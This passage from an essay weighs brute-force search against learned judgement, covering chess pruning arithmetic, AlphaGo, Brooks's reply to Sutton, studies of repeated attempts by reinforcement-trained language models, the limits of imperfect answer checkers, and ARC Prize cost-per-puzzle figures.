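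Brute force in the strict sense, checking every sequence of moves, didn't win even in chess, though people sometimes take the essay to mean that it wins. If each position allows 30 moves and a program looks 12 moves ahead, counting both players' moves, there are about 5 × 10^17 sequences. Deep Blue, at 200 million positions a second, would need 84 years to go through them. Alpha-beta pruning, at its best, cuts the number to about 1.5 billion, which takes seven seconds. Faster chips made Deep Blue possible only because pruning had already removed almost all of the work.

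Go is an even clearer case. After Deep Blue's first match with Kasparov, Dubuque (1996), in *brute-force vs. intuition in math & chess*, wrote that brute-force search "fails miserably" in games with more possible moves, such as Go. He was right about brute force but wrong about what computers could do. AlphaGo, a forerunner of AlphaZero, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 by using a network to decide which few moves to consider. In a reply to Dubuque that has held up well, Marc Le Brun had warned against confusing arguments about brute force with arguments against power, since "more power also enables more elegance and depth".

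The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within days, in an essay called "A Better Lesson". Brooks pointed out that the networks that succeeded in computer vision had human insight built into their design. They treat an object the same way wherever it appears in a picture, so they don't have to learn to recognise it separately in each position. People had also chosen the networks' structure and collected the training examples.

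Sutton can accept most of this. He objects to people building their own discoveries into machines, not to machines being selective, and he wanted AI that could discover things as we do. AlphaZero fits that description, because it learned which moves to ignore without any human games. So the bitter lesson that people shouldn't supply the judgement doesn't really conflict with the pi reply's point that something has to supply it.

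Brooks's examples show that the line between computation and judgement is hard to draw, since somebody has to invent the general method. The lesson is also based on the methods that worked, while plenty of others, including universal search, can use unlimited computing and have never worked well.

### Giving a language model hundreds of attempts

Language models made it possible to ask the same question about reasoning. Developers first train a base model to predict text. They often then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeed more likely. This greatly improves results in mathematics and programming, but it might do so by teaching the model new methods or by making it more likely to use methods it already had.

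In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting the problems they solved at least once. The models trained with reinforcement learning did much better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and often overtook them. On a set of science and mathematics problems called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

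Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. It solves half a problem on average with one attempt at each, and nearly all ten with 100. A trained model that always solves seven and never solves the other three does far better with one attempt at each, but still solves only seven with 100. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training they studied had made models more efficient without giving them abilities the base models lacked. Training a model on a stronger model's worked answers, by contrast, did add new abilities.

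A fair objection is that a lucky guess counts as a solution. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, one of the tests Yue and colleagues used, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guesser would get the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to hard problems and usually found at least one sound solution. They also saw the same pattern in programming, where guessing hardly helps. But when Xumeng Wen and colleagues had another language model check the reasoning as well as the answer, a trained model stayed ahead of its base model even at 1,024 attempts.

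Other researchers thought that the training had been too short. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of puzzles, and it learned to solve some that its base model had failed on every attempt. In another 2025 experiment, Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model some invented operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of them. The model then solved problems that combined more than two. By contrast, Fang Wu and colleagues found that training usually lost more rare solutions than it gained.

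I would not read too much into whether a base model "can" solve a problem. It gives nearly every string of text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would write any proof, as Ashby's air molecules would. A model that fails a few hundred times could also still have a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding on each attempt. I find it more interesting that hundreds of attempts were often enough, when random typing would have needed more than the universe could supply. That means the base models already had most of the judgement, and reinforcement learning cut the number of attempts needed by a further factor of a hundred or so. These models were small by the standards of late 2026, and the experiments don't show how much larger models would gain from longer training.

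### Recognising the right answer

Counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds assumes that somebody can pick out the right attempt. For software repairs, running tests can show which attempts work. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), by Bradley Brown and colleagues, a model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software faults with one attempt at each and 56% with 250.

More attempts helped much less on mathematical problems without an automatic checker. Raising the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 increased the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when the final answer was chosen by majority vote or by models trained to score answers, the share answered correctly rose at best from 40.5% to 41.4%. As in Borges's library, the right text was almost always there, but these methods failed to pick it out for more than half of the problems.

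Voting helps only if the right answer is the most common one. If a model gives the right answer 10% of the time and makes one particular mistake 20% of the time, more votes make that mistake more likely to win.

An imperfect test also limits what more attempts can achieve. Suppose 1% of attempts are right, and the test passes all of those but also passes 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 right answers and 495 wrong ones pass, so an answer that passes has only a 17% chance of being right. With a million attempts the chance is still 17%. To raise it, the searcher needs a better test or a better model.

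This is why repeated attempts work so well on formal proofs, which a computer can check line by line, and badly on questions such as whether a business plan is wise. When checking an answer takes as much judgement as producing one, making more attempts only postpones the need for judgement until it is time to choose among them.

### What a puzzle costs

ARC Prize, a nonprofit co-founded by François Chollet, publishes the cost of each result next to the score. Its first two tests, ARC-AGI-1 and the harder ARC-AGI-2, are sets of coloured-grid puzzles. The solver sees a few example grids before and after a change, and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

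Each puzzle's examples provide a partial test of any proposed solution, so repeated attempts help. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had the language model GPT-4o write about 8,000 short programs for each puzzle and used the examples to reject most of them. Each doubling of the number of programs raised the score by about three percentage points. That December, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. The higher score took 172 times as much computing, an average gain of 1.6 points per doubling.

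Better models soon made that look very expensive.

| System and date | Test | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts (December 2024) | ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5% | About $4,500 (estimate) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | ARC-AGI-1 | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | 98% | $0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | ARC-AGI-2 | 77% | $0.96 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (February 2026) | ARC-AGI-2 | 84.6% | $13.62 |

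In the last two rows, Deep Think, which explores several lines of thought in parallel, cost 14 times as much per puzzle as Gemini 3.1 Pro and failed on about a third fewer puzzles. The extra cost could be well worth it for one important problem. But in the 14 months from o3's preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle fell more than 8,000-fold while the score rose.

Better judgement explains only part of that fall in price, which also reflects cheaper hardware and what companies choose to charge. Developers may also have trained the later models on similar puzzles. If so, some of the gain wouldn't count as intelligence under Chollet's definition, which counts practice against a system. The price of solving a puzzle also leaves out the computation used in training. Some of the computation was done earlier, as it was for the chess network that learned from 24 years of Stockfish's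 searching.
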